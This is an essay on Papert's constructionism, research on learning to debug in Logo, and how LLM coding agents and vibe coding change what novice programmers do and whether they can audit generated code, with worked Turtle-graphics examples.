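# Learning by Programming When a Language Model Writes the Code, and How Novices Audit the Result

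## Learning by programming, and what code-writing models changed

The mathematician Seymour Papert developed a theory of learning called constructionism at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It holds that people learn especially well while making something that others can see and examine, such as a poem or a sand castle. Papert's main example was the computer program, and he spent much of his career giving children programs to write. A child in one of his classrooms who wanted a program had to build it and find out why it went wrong. AI systems called language models can now turn a request in ordinary language into working code, so a beginner can get a program without writing or reading a line of it. It is less clear what she has learned by then, or whether she could tell if the program were faulty.

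### Building knowledge and building things

Papert started from the ideas of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, with whom he worked in Geneva around 1960. Piaget's view, constructivism, is that learners build their knowledge themselves and cannot receive it ready-made. *Piaget's Constructivism, Papert's Constructionism*, by the psychologist Edith Ackermann, argues that teaching is therefore always indirect, because children interpret what they hear in the light of what they already believe, and that they often have good reasons to keep a belief that an expert has just told them is wrong. On Piaget's account, a pupil who learns something from a lecture has built that knowledge just as much as a pupil who learns it in a workshop.

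Constructionism accepts all this and adds that the building of knowledge "happens especially felicitously" when the learner is consciously making a "public entity" (Papert and Harel, 1991, *Situating Constructionism*). Papert (1993) explained in *The Children's Machine* that other people can discuss, probe and admire such a product, and that construction in the world supports construction in the head. He traced the idea to the soap carving he used to see in an art room on his way to a mathematics class, and he wanted mathematics to be more like it. The art pupils carved for weeks, with time to dream, drop an idea or look at a neighbour's work, while the mathematics pupils solved small problems and moved on.

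Papert and Harel distinguished a weak claim for constructionism, that learning by making suits some people better than the usual methods, from a strong claim, that it is better for everyone than what schools mostly do. If only some children in a classroom flourish when they learn this way, that supports only the weak claim.

Papert's term for what schools mostly do is instructionism, the belief that education improves when instruction improves. He explained it most plainly in *Constructionism vs. Instructionism*, a video speech to Japanese educators in the 1980s. An instructionist who gets computers will use them to instruct. The term is an opponent's label, and it would be unfair to apply it to teaching in general. Papert said it would be "silly" to question the value of instruction as such, but he wanted to get the most learning from the least teaching.

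The tool for this was Logo, a programming language for children that Papert designed with Wally Feurzeig and Cynthia Solomon in 1967. Its best-known feature is the Turtle, a small robot or on-screen marker that draws a line as it moves. The command FORWARD 100 moves it a hundred steps, and RIGHT 90 turns it in place 90 degrees to the right. A child can then define a new command, such as SQUARE, and use it in later programs. In *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert contrasted Logo, in which the child programs the computer, with the computer-aided instruction of the time, in which the computer "is being used to program the child".

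Papert liked to argue from cases. In the speech, he described a girl in the weakest mathematics group at a Boston school who joined a project in which children spent two or three months writing software to explain fractions to other people. At first she copied the textbook's shaded pies. Later she drew a house and labelled its parts to show that fractions turn up everywhere, and she moved to the top mathematics group and stayed there. Papert argued that fractions had become her own knowledge rather than the teacher's, so she could now benefit from the ordinary lessons, which she was still attending. The story is weak evidence because an advocate picked the case, and nobody can separate the effect of the programming from that of the lessons or the attention the project brought her.

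Two of Papert's remarks in *Mindstorms* apply directly to language models. The first is about the starship computer in *Star Trek*, which answers hard questions quickly and correctly. Papert noticed that the crew who use it still think much as people in the twentieth century did. He called such help instrumental, and wanted contact with computers to instead change how people think even when no computer is near. The second is his definition of programming as nothing more than communicating with a computer in a language that it and the user can both "understand", which would include asking a language model for a program in English.

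But Papert expected children to learn mathematics by using the programming language. He compared learning it through Logo to learning French by living in France, because a child cannot make the Turtle draw a triangle without telling it how far to turn. A child who types "draw a triangle" to a language model has communicated with a computer without having to think about an angle. Whether that loss is serious depends on what she does next. People who think constructionism survives can point out that Papert also compared the computer to a poet's pencil, and hoped it would become an invisible part of making things.

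### From chat assistants to coding agents

Papert's speech includes a film of boys who have programmed a game in which one car tries to crash into two others. They argue over whether making it or playing it is more fun, and one of them complains that "if you want to play it, you've got to make it". For about forty years after that, a child who wanted a game of his own design had little choice but to program it himself.

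He now has one, the language model (LLM). Its developers train it on large amounts of text, including program code, until it can produce text and code on request. The boy could describe the three cars in a sentence or two and be playing within minutes. The software around the model determines how much of the code he would still work with himself.

A chat assistant answers questions and offers code, but the user has to put that code in the right place, run the program and paste any error message back into the chat. Even a learner who copies everything therefore has some chance to look at the code.

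A coding agent takes over most of this handling. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison defines agents as software that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The software sends the user's request to a language model with a list of available tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, and returns the result to the model. In a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, one of those tools runs code, so the agent can write a program, test it and fix errors before the user sees anything. A learner can still open the file and read the code, but she doesn't have to.

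The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a style of programming with a language model in which he accepted every change it proposed without reading it and pasted error messages back without comment. Some people now use the term for any programming with a language model. Willison thinks this is a mistake, because it is useful to have a separate word for code that nobody has reviewed. The narrow sense is also the one that matters for learners. It covers a user who prompts, tries out the result and pays little or no attention to the code, but not a pupil who reads and questions everything an agent writes.

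Even self-described vibe coders look at the code more than the definition suggests. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, searched YouTube and Twitch for recordings of people vibe coding while thinking aloud, and analysed five videos totalling about eight and a half hours. The programmers scanned the generated code quickly, tested the application, and sometimes edited by hand. Sarkar and Drosos concluded that vibe coding still requires expertise, but shifts it towards judging code rapidly and deciding when to step in. None of the recordings showed anyone without programming expertise, so this conclusion can't be extended to beginners.

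Coding models have meanwhile become very capable. One common measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and about twelve hours for its successor two and a half months later. The second estimate was imprecise, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measurement was becoming harder still by November.

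Working programmers describe the same change. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, wrote in late November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can build any software a person can imagine and clearly describe, and that he doubts he will ever go back to typing most of his code. This is one very experienced programmer's account, and his claim depends heavily on the person being able to describe the software clearly.

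The models still fail on professional work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested them on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as getting billing or taxes right. The best setup, which used the slightly older Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, not all of them programming. None of the models met the standard the group sets for an employee.

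An introductory programming exercise is far easier than any of this, and a beginner can reasonably expect the model's answer to run. But METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and the tasks from private companies depend on rules that an outsider wouldn't know. Either problem can produce code that runs but doesn't do what the person wanted. Beginners are still learning to say what they want, so I would be surprised if they met this less often than professionals do.

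### Learning, comprehension and audit

A learner audits a program by reading it, tracing it (working out by hand what each line does) and testing it, to decide whether it does what it should and to find any faults. She needs a specification to judge it against, which for a beginner may be no more than a clear idea of the picture she wants it to produce. Auditing is one of three abilities that a learner may or may not have after a model has written her code, and people arguing about AI in the classroom often confuse the three.

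- **Does the learner still learn?** The test is to take the model away and set a different task.
- **Does the learner understand this particular program?** Here she may keep the code in front of her, and has to say what it does and how a change would alter it.
- **Can the learner tell when it is wrong?** To find out, a teacher has to give her a program that may contain a fault, without telling her whether it does.

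A small example shows how the answers come apart. Suppose a pupil asks for a Logo command that draws a regular polygon with any number of sides, and gets this:

```
TO POLYGON :SIDES
  REPEAT :SIDES [FORWARD 50 RIGHT 180 - 360 / :SIDES]
END
```

She types POLYGON 4 and a square appears, but the command is wrong. It turns the Turtle by 180 − 360/*n* degrees, which is the angle inside each corner of a polygon with *n* sides. It should use the angle outside the corner, 360/*n*. Both angles are 90 degrees when *n* is 4, so the square is the only polygon the command draws correctly. POLYGON 3 draws an open figure, half the outline of a hexagon, and POLYGON 6 draws a triangle twice. A current model would be unlikely to make this mistake, but the example is useful because it fits on one line.

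A pupil might read that line and correctly explain that the Turtle goes forward and turns once for each side, and that changing 50 to 100 would double the size of the drawing. She might even work out that the turn for a triangle is 60 degrees, and approve the program because she remembers that the corners of an equilateral triangle measure 60 degrees. She would then have approved a faulty program even though she could say what every part of it does.

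Her neighbour can't read Logo, but he tries POLYGON 3 and sees the gap. He has done the first half of an audit, since he knows the program is wrong but not where. He complains to the model, which changes the turn to 360 / :SIDES, and now his program is correct. If his teacher asks him a week later to draw a five-pointed star without the model, he may do no better than he would have before he started.

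Another pupil sees the same gap, gets up and walks the triangle on the classroom floor. She finds that she turns 120 degrees at each corner and has turned through a full circle by the time she faces the way she began. She has learned this from a program she did not write, and it will help her with the star, where the Turtle turns through two full circles, 144 degrees at each of five points.

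## How Papert thought debugging teaches, and what the Logo studies found

The pupil who walked her triangle on the classroom floor was using a method that Papert recommended. He expected a child's first attempt at a program to fail, and he thought she would learn a lot by finding out why. In *Mindstorms* he describes one such failure by a girl named Pamela, whose program is short enough to trace in full.

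Pamela goes through the building loop. A child decides what she wants the program to do, writes the code, runs it, sees how the result differs from what she wanted, finds the cause and fixes it. Then she runs the program again and often finds another difference.

### Pamela's house

Pamela had already taught the Turtle to draw a square and a triangle. She wanted a house, and saw that she could make one by putting the triangle on top of the square. Papert prints several versions of both commands. With the short ones, slightly simplified, her program looks like this:

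```
TO SQUARE
  REPEAT 4 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90]
END

TO TRIANGLE
  REPEAT 3 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 120]
END

TO HOUSE
  SQUARE
  TRIANGLE
END
```

Pamela typed HOUSE, and the triangle came out inside the square. She could see this was wrong without being told, because she knew what a house looks like. Papert remarks that a child who gets a wrong answer in a mathematics class typically tries to forget it as fast as possible. But Pamela still wanted her house, so she had a reason to study the mistake.

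She diagnosed it by walking along the Turtle's track, which a reader can trace on paper. If the Turtle starts at (0, 0), facing north, where the first number counts steps to the right and the second counts steps up, SQUARE takes it up the left wall to (0, 100), across to (100, 100), down to (100, 0) and back to (0, 0). The fourth RIGHT 90 leaves it facing north again. TRIANGLE therefore sends it up the same wall to (0, 100), where it turns 120 degrees to the right and faces down into the square. It then goes to (86.6, 50) and back to (0, 0).

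Pamela saw that the triangle ended up inside the square because its first turn was a right turn, so she could fix it with a triangle that turns left. The Turtle now goes up the left wall, turns away from the square and reaches (−86.6, 50). This was better, but the roof sticks out of the left wall and the house lies on its side. After a little more walking, she found the second repair, which was to add RIGHT 90 as the first step of HOUSE. The Turtle then starts facing east, which rotates the whole drawing a quarter-turn clockwise so that the house stands upright.

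Papert adds that another common way to fix the original bug is to insert RIGHT 30 between SQUARE and TRIANGLE, and that this also produces the sideways house. The claim sounds right because the slopes of an upright equilateral triangle lean 30 degrees away from the vertical, so a Turtle facing north should turn 30 degrees before drawing a roof. A reader who remembers some geometry will probably accept the claim without checking it.

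But the repair fails. After SQUARE, the Turtle is at (0, 0) facing north. It turns 30 degrees to the right, goes up to (50, 86.6), down to (100, 0) and back along the ground. The triangle is now upright, but it is on the floor of the house, inside the square, because the Turtle turned by the correct angle in the wrong place. If it had gone FORWARD 100 before turning, it would have drawn the roof on top of the square.

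RIGHT 30 does work with the first SQUARE that Papert prints, which stops as soon as the fourth side is finished. He writes out every move one by one, but a shorter program takes the Turtle along the same path:

```
TO SQUARE
  REPEAT 3 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90]
  FORWARD 100
END
```

This draws the same square, but without the last turn the Turtle ends up facing west. RIGHT 30 then points it up and to the left, and the triangle lands on the left wall, where Pamela's left-turning triangle put it. With this SQUARE, however, Pamela would never have seen her bug. Her original triangle would have come out on the ground to the left of the square, and her repair would have put it below the ground. The table gives the result for each combination, before anyone adds the final RIGHT 90.

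| What follows SQUARE | SQUARE with four turns (ends facing north) | SQUARE with three turns (ends facing west) |
|---|---|---|
| The original TRIANGLE | Inside the square | On the ground, to the left of the square |
| The left-turning TRIANGLE | On the left wall | Below the ground, touching the square at one corner |
| RIGHT 30, then the original TRIANGLE | Inside the square | On the left wall |

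No single version of SQUARE makes both of Papert's repairs work. This is a small slip, and Papert had introduced the idea that explains it, the Turtle's state, just before he introduced Pamela. The state consists of the Turtle's position and heading. Papert notes that some versions of SQUARE return the Turtle to its original state and others do not, and that programs that restore the state are easier to understand and reuse.

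Anyone who typed in the RIGHT 30 repair would see at once that the triangle was still inside. Someone with only the printed page has to trace the code. If she reads RIGHT 30 by itself, she checks whether 30 degrees is a sensible angle for a roof, and it is. Tracing makes her write down the Turtle's position and heading when that line runs, which depend on where another procedure left it.

### An object to think with

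Pamela didn't work out any coordinates. She found the bug with her feet, and Papert designed the Turtle so that she could.

Papert got the idea from his childhood. As a small boy he loved the gears in cars, and when he later met equations such as 3*x* + 4*y* = 10, he pictured them as gears and found them easy. He could also imagine his own body turning with a wheel. He called the gears an "object-to-think-with", a familiar thing that helps a person reason about something abstract, and he wanted the Turtle to become one for children who had never cared about gears. The Turtle has a position, like a point in ordinary geometry, but it also faces a direction, as a person does, so a child can put herself in its place.

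Papert called this "playing Turtle". When a child asked how to draw a circle, the teacher did not give the answer, but encouraged the child to walk in a circle and describe the walk. The child might say that you take a little step forward, turn a little, and keep doing it. That is nearly a program already:

```
REPEAT 360 [FORWARD 1 RIGHT 1]
```

The child has written down how she does something herself, so if the drawing comes out wrong, she has found a place where her description doesn't match how she walks. Papert thought that children who worked this way would come to examine their own thinking, which he said even most adults don't do.

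He also expected children who programmed to feel differently about mistakes. Many children, he wrote, are held back by the belief that you have either "got it" or "got it wrong". A program almost never works the first time, so the useful question is whether it can be fixed. Pamela's sideways house would have been a wrong answer on a mathematics test, but her program needed only one more line.

Papert expected children to learn mathematics from this work, such as what an angle is, and also how to solve problems and how to learn. Pamela had split a house into a square and a triangle, and the child with the circle had looked for a problem she could already solve. The mathematician George Polya had recommended both strategies, and Papert thought they had not caught on in schools partly because school arithmetic offers few good occasions to use them.

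The geometry could be useful to Pamela even if she only used it in Logo, but the general strategies are supposed to help her with everything else, so we should see her using them away from the computer too. That is a claim about transfer, which means using what one has learned in one task on a different one. Psychologists had long been wary of such claims. In the 1920s Edward Thorndike thought he had disproved the idea that learning Latin trains the mind for other subjects.

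### Planning after a year of Logo

Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, tested the claim at Bank Street College of Education in New York. They thought it plausible that programming *can* discipline a child's thinking, especially if a teacher uses it to teach thinking skills explicitly. They attributed to Papert the much stronger prediction that it *will* do so through the child's own exploration. They had noticed that teachers took this prediction seriously and gave little direct instruction. They measured planning because programmers have to break a task into parts and order them.

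Their first study followed 32 children at a private school in Manhattan, half of them aged 8 or 9 and half 11 or 12. In each age group, eight children learned Logo and eight did not. The Logo teachers gave some simple lessons in the first weeks, then mainly answered questions while the children worked on their own projects. The Logo pupils programmed for about 30 hours over the year.

The planning task involved no computer. Each child looked at a transparent map of a classroom and planned, thinking aloud, the shortest route on which one person could do six chores, such as watering the plants and washing the tables. The chores came to at least 39 separate acts. The child traced each plan with a pointer, and could make as many plans as she liked. Pea and Kurland scored a plan by how far it exceeded the shortest possible route:

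score = 100 − 100 × (length of plan − shortest length) / shortest length

A plan half as long again as it needed to be would score 50.

The children got better at this by learning to combine chores. At first they tended to go through the list one chore at a time, but later they noticed that they could wash a table and push in its chairs on the same visit. This is a sort of debugging, and both groups did it. Pea and Kurland repeated the task four months later and found no significant difference between the groups in either the efficiency of the plans or the decisions the children voiced while planning.

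The Logo children did have the higher average score in all eight comparisons, and the younger ones finished on 86 against 67 for their classmates without Logo. With eight children in each group and a strict threshold for significance, Pea and Kurland could easily have missed a real difference. But the Logo children were mostly ahead at the first session too, and the researchers had picked children who had already spent a lot of time with Logo. Between the two sessions, the final plans of the children without Logo improved by about 20 points in both age groups. Those of the Logo children improved by 16 points among the younger ones and 11 among the older, who had little room left to improve. So four more months of Logo don't seem to have produced the lead.

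For their second study, a year later in the same school, Pea and Kurland made the task much more like programming. They tested 64 children, half of whom had been learning Logo, with more lessons from their teachers than in the first study. The children planned chores for a one-armed robot, using commands such as WALK TO THE SHELF and PICK UP THE SPONGE. An experimenter typed in the commands, and the computer rejected any impossible step, such as wiping a table without the sponge. Every child made three plans and learned how long each would take the robot. Half the children could also watch the robot's route on the screen, step by step, and got a printed copy of the plan.

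Pea and Kurland found none of the differences that would suggest programming had taught these children to plan and debug. The Logo group did not make faster plans than the other children, use the feedback more, think longer before starting, or more often improve an existing plan instead of beginning again. The best possible plan took the robot 900 seconds. On the third attempt, the Logo children's plans averaged about 1,160 seconds and the other children's about 1,135. Plans by sixteen adults who had never programmed averaged 979 seconds.

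The children made little use of the feedback. They rarely asked to see the list of remaining chores or the plan so far, although an on-screen message kept reminding them that they could. Those who could watch the robot carry out their plan tended not to watch for long. Although they had a program, a run and a measured gap, they mostly skipped the part of the building loop in which Papert thought they would learn.

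But the task gave them little reason to behave differently. Children who kept more of their first plan did no better on their second, and those who kept more of their second did only slightly better on their third. A child who had learned to debug patiently in Logo would have gained almost nothing by doing so on this task, so the study is better evidence about planning than about debugging.

A planning test was also a hard way to show that Logo helps. Pea and Kurland cite an observation that people who program in Logo often do little or no planning, because they can run each attempt immediately. Pamela, for example, didn't plan her roof. Thirty hours of Logo may be good practice in trial and error rather than in planning.

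Pea and Kurland offered three possible explanations for their results: Logo might be flawed, the children might have needed more time, or discovery learning might not be enough to teach planning. They thought the last was the most likely, and complained that Papert had offered educators a Logo classroom with no curriculum, which left teachers knowing that they should not teach but not what to do instead. Their second study only partly fits this explanation. The children had more lessons that year and still showed no benefit, but the lessons covered programming concepts and techniques, which a child can learn without learning to plan a morning's chores.

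### What Papert could answer

Papert had set out much of his defence in *Mindstorms*, four years before these results appeared. He wrote that a psychologist who had tried to measure what the gears did for him when he was two would probably have found nothing, because the effects came many years later. He also compared the computer experience of the children he had studied so far to a week or two on holiday in France, but he had in mind something more like living there. He wrote that the right conditions were "very different" from the access to computers that was becoming normal in schools.

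By this standard, 30 hours in a year is only brief exposure. The Bank Street classrooms were unusually well equipped for the time, with about one computer for every four pupils, but the children typically had only two 45-minute turns a week. Papert had also denied that computers would inevitably have the effects he hoped for, and said that most systems then in use did not have them.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the Bank Street studies refuted constructionism. But if the benefits appear only after many years, and only in a kind of classroom that hardly exists, no study of an ordinary school year can provide evidence against them, and an ordinary school has no evidence that it will get them. Pea and Kurland argued that it would take "a great leap of faith" to continue for years with discovery learning whose effects nobody could demonstrate.

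Another defence, which seems stronger, is that Papert did not want teachers to leave children alone. When his imagined child asked for a circle, the teacher taught her the method of walking it and describing the walk. He wrote that a child with less experience might need help, which should consist mainly of teaching this method. Someone who sets up a Logo corner and lets the children get on with it has left out part of what Papert described. Daniel Watt, who wrote a book on learning with Logo, made a similar point when Education Week (1983) asked him about the Bank Street research. He said Logo "is not magic" and needs a lot of planning and good educators, which he didn't think any place had yet.

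The disagreement is then about how much a teacher has to do. Papert thought children would largely pick up debugging in a culture where people debug. If he was wrong, children need to be taught to debug.

### Teaching children to debug

David Klahr and Sharon Carver tried this in the 1980s, beginning with Logo courses roughly like those Papert favoured, in which a teacher introduces new commands and perhaps suggests projects, and the children then choose their own. Pupils in these courses did not discover effective debugging for themselves. *The code is lava* (Kerslake, 2023) quotes Klahr and Carver's conclusion that without explicit instruction neither students nor teachers developed more than "the most meager debugging skills".

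Klahr and Carver then worked out, step by step, what a person has to know and do to debug, and taught children to follow the steps. In Carver's doctoral research, these lessons were part of a Logo course of 24 two-hour sessions over about six months, half on Turtle drawings and half on programs that process lists. The children became better at debugging programs and also used the skill on debugging tasks that didn't involve programming.

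This result goes against Papert's expectation that children would develop debugging skills through their own discoveries, but it supports his more ambitious idea that learning to debug programs teaches a child something she can use elsewhere. The course's 48 hours are fairly close to the 30 hours at Bank Street, so the difference in results is probably due more to what the children were taught, and to testing them on debugging instead of planning, than to the time they spent.

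Explicit teaching of debugging strategies does not work for every child. Kerslake taught them to nine elementary-school pupils in an eight-week course on Turtle drawing in Python, and recorded the pupils thinking aloud as they debugged. One group adopted the strategies and succeeded with them, but showed signs of mental overload. Another used them sparingly and relied on good strategies of their own. A third group still did not understand what the strategies were for after eight weeks of lessons, and gave up during the final challenge. Nine children are too few to estimate how common each outcome is.

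Studies of other skills show a similar pattern. *Research on Logo* (Clements and Meredith, 1992) reviewed the work on mathematics and problem solving and found that exposure to Logo alone gave mixed results. The most positive results came when a teacher helped children notice the strategies they were using and showed them where else those strategies would apply. Planning didn't transfer at Bank Street, but it did in one study whose teachers insisted that children plan a procedure before writing it. Those children used planning and drawing more when they solved mathematical problems away from Logo.

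The review gives an example of such help from a class of first graders who were drawing rectangles with the Turtle. One boy, who had already made several upright rectangles, decided to draw a tilted one, but it was not obvious to him that the same turns would work. When he stopped at the first corner, the teacher asked how much he had turned before. At the next corner he asked aloud what turn to use, and she asked how many turns he had been using. He then finished the rectangle easily. The teacher never told him the answer, but he might not have found the rule without her questions.

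Clements and Meredith also say that, without such prompting, some pupils keep adjusting a drawing until it looks about right and do not progress to thinking about the properties of the shape. They may have little reason to change until someone gives them a task that they can't solve by eye. These pupils intend, run and repair, but they never diagnose. Pamela could also have nudged the triangle about until it sat on the square, and she would have got her house without learning why the triangle had been inside.

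Children also improved fairly consistently after Logo in monitoring, which means checking one's own work while solving a problem. In one study, children read that Albert's sister was three times his age when he was 6. Albert is now 10 and has worked out that she is 30, and the children had to say how old she will be when he is 12. The sister was 18 when Albert was 6, so she is 22 now and will be 24. Children who had worked with Logo were more likely to notice Albert's mistake and correct it. This task is very close to an audit, since the child has to doubt an answer she is given. All the studies that found such gains in monitoring used active teaching, so we can't tell from them what Logo would have done without it.

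### What many studies found together

*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) is a meta-analysis that averages 539 measured effects from 105 studies. It expresses each effect as *g*, the difference in scores between people who had learned programming and people who had not, in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

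Their overall average was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programming learner scored higher than about 69% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The average for near transfer, to skills close to programming, was 0.75, with a much wider interval from 0.39 to 1.11. The effect for far transfer, to less similar skills, was moderate. The overall average agrees fairly well with Clements and Meredith's 1992 report that students with programming experience scored about 16 percentile points higher than others on tests of problem solving.

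An average effect of half a standard deviation is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to program does nothing for thinking in general, but it conflicts less with the Bank Street results than it may seem. By a rough calculation that ignores the repeated measurements, comparing two groups of 16 children at Pea and Kurland's significance threshold would detect an effect of this size only about one time in ten. With 32 in each group, the chance is about one in four. Their second study would very probably have detected an effect twice as large. Pea and Kurland therefore give good reason to doubt that a year of Logo transforms how children plan, but they can't rule out a moderate improvement.

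The average does not show where the improvement comes from. It combines many courses with different languages, teachers and tests, and pupils who learn programming get the building loop and the teaching together. The classroom studies suggest that the teaching matters a great deal. They do not show that it would work as well without anything to build, because neither Klahr and Carver nor the teachers in the Logo reviews tried to teach debugging to children who had no programs.

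### Writing code and finding faults in it

The evidence that people learn to debug by writing programs is surprisingly weak, even though their programs don't work at first and they have to fix them.

*A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (Kurland, Pea and colleagues, 1986) found that many high-school students had only a rudimentary understanding of programming after two years of courses. It also found no transfer to other subjects, which is unsurprising if the students had learned so little programming.

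Debugging seems to take more than the ability to write programs. In the 1970s John Gould and Paul Drongowski gave programmers printed programs, told them that each contained exactly one bug, and timed them. Their work helped to establish that locating a bug is harder than noticing that something is wrong or fixing it. They also reported that programmers debug code faster when they have worked on it before. A person who debugs only her own programs therefore has an advantage that she will not have with a stranger's.

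Kerslake reviews several later studies in which researchers asked people to think aloud as they debugged. Robin Jeffries compared four first-year undergraduates with six graduate students on two printed programs that each contained several bugs. The undergraduates missed 21% of the bugs and the graduate students 8%. The undergraduates read the code from top to bottom, while the graduate students followed the order in which the computer would run it, as one does when tracing. The undergraduates also introduced new errors, which the graduate students rarely did.

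Leo Gugerty and Gary Olson gave a similar pair of groups one program in Pascal, which everyone knew, and one in Logo, which was new to them all. The graduate students were faster and introduced few or no new bugs. Gugerty and Olson concluded that the graduate students debugged better because they understood the programs better, which gave them better ideas about where a fault might be. The graduate students also added commands to print out what the program was doing more often, in 50% of cases compared with 30% for the other group.

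These comparisons can't show which kind of practice made the difference, because graduate students have written more programs than undergraduates and have also read and debugged more. A study by Iris Vessey comes closer to separating these kinds of practice. Her 16 participants were all professional programmers at one company, and their manager had labelled each as a good or a poor debugger. Vessey watched them work on increasingly difficult problems and could tell them apart by their strategies. All of them wrote code for a living, so their work had evidently not made them equally good at finding faults. But she classified people by their strategies in the first place, and the sample was small, so the study shows that such differences exist but gives little evidence of how large or common they are.

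The children in Klahr and Carver's early courses are probably the most relevant case. They had written Logo programs, run them and seen them go wrong, but their debugging skills were meagre until they were taught to debug. Computer scientists had been asking for such teaching since 1971. According to Kerslake, universities and schools have mostly ignored them, and teachers who do cover debugging usually do so in a separate lesson or unit.

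Writing code may still help people learn to debug, though for many it isn't enough on its own. If Gugerty and Olson are right that debugging depends on comprehension, whatever helps people understand programs should also help them find faults, and writing programs may well help them understand.

### The baseline for claims about language models

Many children who programmed in Logo never walked the Turtle's path to find a wrong turn, as Pamela did, or did so only when a teacher prompted them. People who worry that language models erode learning often compare her with a pupil who asks a model for the code to draw a house, which makes past learning look better than it was. The fair comparison is with similar pupils, under the same teaching, who write the code themselves.

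How much learning a language model could take away therefore depends on how the class is taught. The Logo studies give little reason to expect large gains in planning or debugging when children are left to explore, so the absence of such gains among pupils who use a model is not yet evidence of a loss. Pupils have more to lose in a class where the teacher makes them stop, trace and explain what went wrong. A reasonable guess is that programming courses have improved other thinking skills by half a standard deviation on average, and skills close to programming by three-quarters of a standard deviation, although the second figure is quite uncertain.

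Audit results need even more care to interpret. Undergraduates who had learned to program without a model still missed about a fifth of the bugs in Jeffries's two programs. If a class that delegates its code to a model misses a fifth of the bugs in a similar test, we can't know whether using the model made a difference until a class that wrote its own code has taken the same test.

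## Which parts of the building loop a model takes over

A pupil who has a language model write her code still has to want something, look at the result and decide whether to keep it. How much of the rest of the building loop she does depends on the software and on how closely she follows what it does.

In the table, the coding-agent column describes a learner who opens the file and reads what the agent wrote. The vibe-coding column describes someone who may use the same agent but looks only at the running program. The last row covers what happens after the program works. The table includes it because Papert wanted children to make things that other people could examine.

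| Step | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intending a result | Learner | Learner | Learner |
| Expressing it in code | Model writes, learner puts the code in place | Agent writes, learner reads | Agent |
| Running it | Learner | Agent, then learner | Agent, then learner |
| Seeing the gap | Learner | Agent finds crashes and failed tests, learner finds the rest | Agent finds crashes and failed tests, learner may find the rest |
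| Diagnosing the cause | Model, from what the learner reports | Agent, with the learner able to check | Agent |
| Repairing it | Model suggests, learner puts the change in place | Agent or learner | Agent, after the learner complains |
| Showing the result | Learner | Learner | Learner |

People move between these columns. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review that drew on 239 sources to define vibe coding, found no agreement on how much freedom the model has. Some developers use the term to mean fully automatic coding, while others still inspect and edit the code.

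Even the intention can come partly from software. In *Can you feel the vibes?*, Gama, Calegario and colleagues (2025) observed 31 undergraduates at a one-day vibe-coding event at a Brazilian university. An app suggested project themes, and the nine teams had little more than an hour to choose an idea, with language models to help them brainstorm. The teams had working demonstrations by the afternoon without asking the mentors for technical help, but the researchers thought they had settled on their ideas too early. This may be due as much to the tight schedule as to the models.

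The biggest change is in expressing the idea. The computer scientist Clayton Lewis describes ordinary programming as translating a problem from its own terms, such as bees and flowers, into variables, lists and statements. In his 2023 paper *Large Language Models and the Psychology of Programming*, he asked GPT-4 for a web page on which a bee visits some flowers and finds the one with the least nectar. GPT-4 did all the translating. Lewis needed six requests, mostly because the bee wouldn't move, but he never looked at the code, and his corrections were remarks like "I'm still not seeing the bee move".

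A learner using a chat assistant still has to run the program herself, and she may skip that step. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which beginners ran AI-generated code only 60% of the time, and 13% submitted such code without running it. A coding agent tests the program first, so the problems she sees will mostly be differences between what the program does and what she wanted.

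Vibe coders ask the AI instead of reading or changing the code themselves, as a programmer would, according to *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study based on interviews and online comments. So a vibe coder diagnoses a problem only well enough to describe it to the AI. For example, it may be enough to say "The roof is in the wrong place" without knowing why it is there.

She can still show the result to other people, but they may have less to discuss with her, because she can't tell them how the roof got onto the house. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Code for All*, addressed this in a month-long online competition for which 229 people signed up. Participants could not edit any code by hand and had to submit their complete chat histories along with the program. The judges scored both the prompts and the product, so the conversation with the model became part of each participant's work.

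### The house as a one-sentence request

Suppose that Pamela, whose roof first came out inside her house, had been able to ask a model for "a Logo program that draws a house, a square with a triangle on top". A correct answer could look like this:

```
TO HOUSE
  REPEAT 4 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90]
  FORWARD 100
  RIGHT 30
  REPEAT 3 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 120]
END
```

The Turtle climbs the left wall before it turns 30 degrees, so the roof sits on top of the square and the house comes out upright the first time. Pamela gets what she wanted with no reason to ask where the Turtle ended up after drawing the square, or which way it was facing.

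She could still run into that question later. The program leaves the Turtle at the top of the left wall, facing 30 degrees to the right of north. If she types HOUSE again, the second house starts from there. It leans to the right and overlaps the first one, with its left wall running up the slope of the first roof. She then has a puzzle much like the one she would have had without the model. But if she asks the model for a row of houses, its code will probably bring the Turtle back to the ground and straighten it between houses, and she will get her row without seeing the problem.

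An ambiguous request causes a different problem. Suppose she asks the model to make the house twice as big. The model might change every 100 to 200, which makes the house twice as tall and twice as wide, so it covers four times as much paper. If she wanted it to cover twice as much, the sides should be about 141 steps long, because 141 × 141 is about twice 100 × 100.

Each program correctly carries out one meaning of "twice as big", so neither has a bug in the usual sense. The fault is in the specification, and nobody can find it by reading the code without asking Pamela what she meant.

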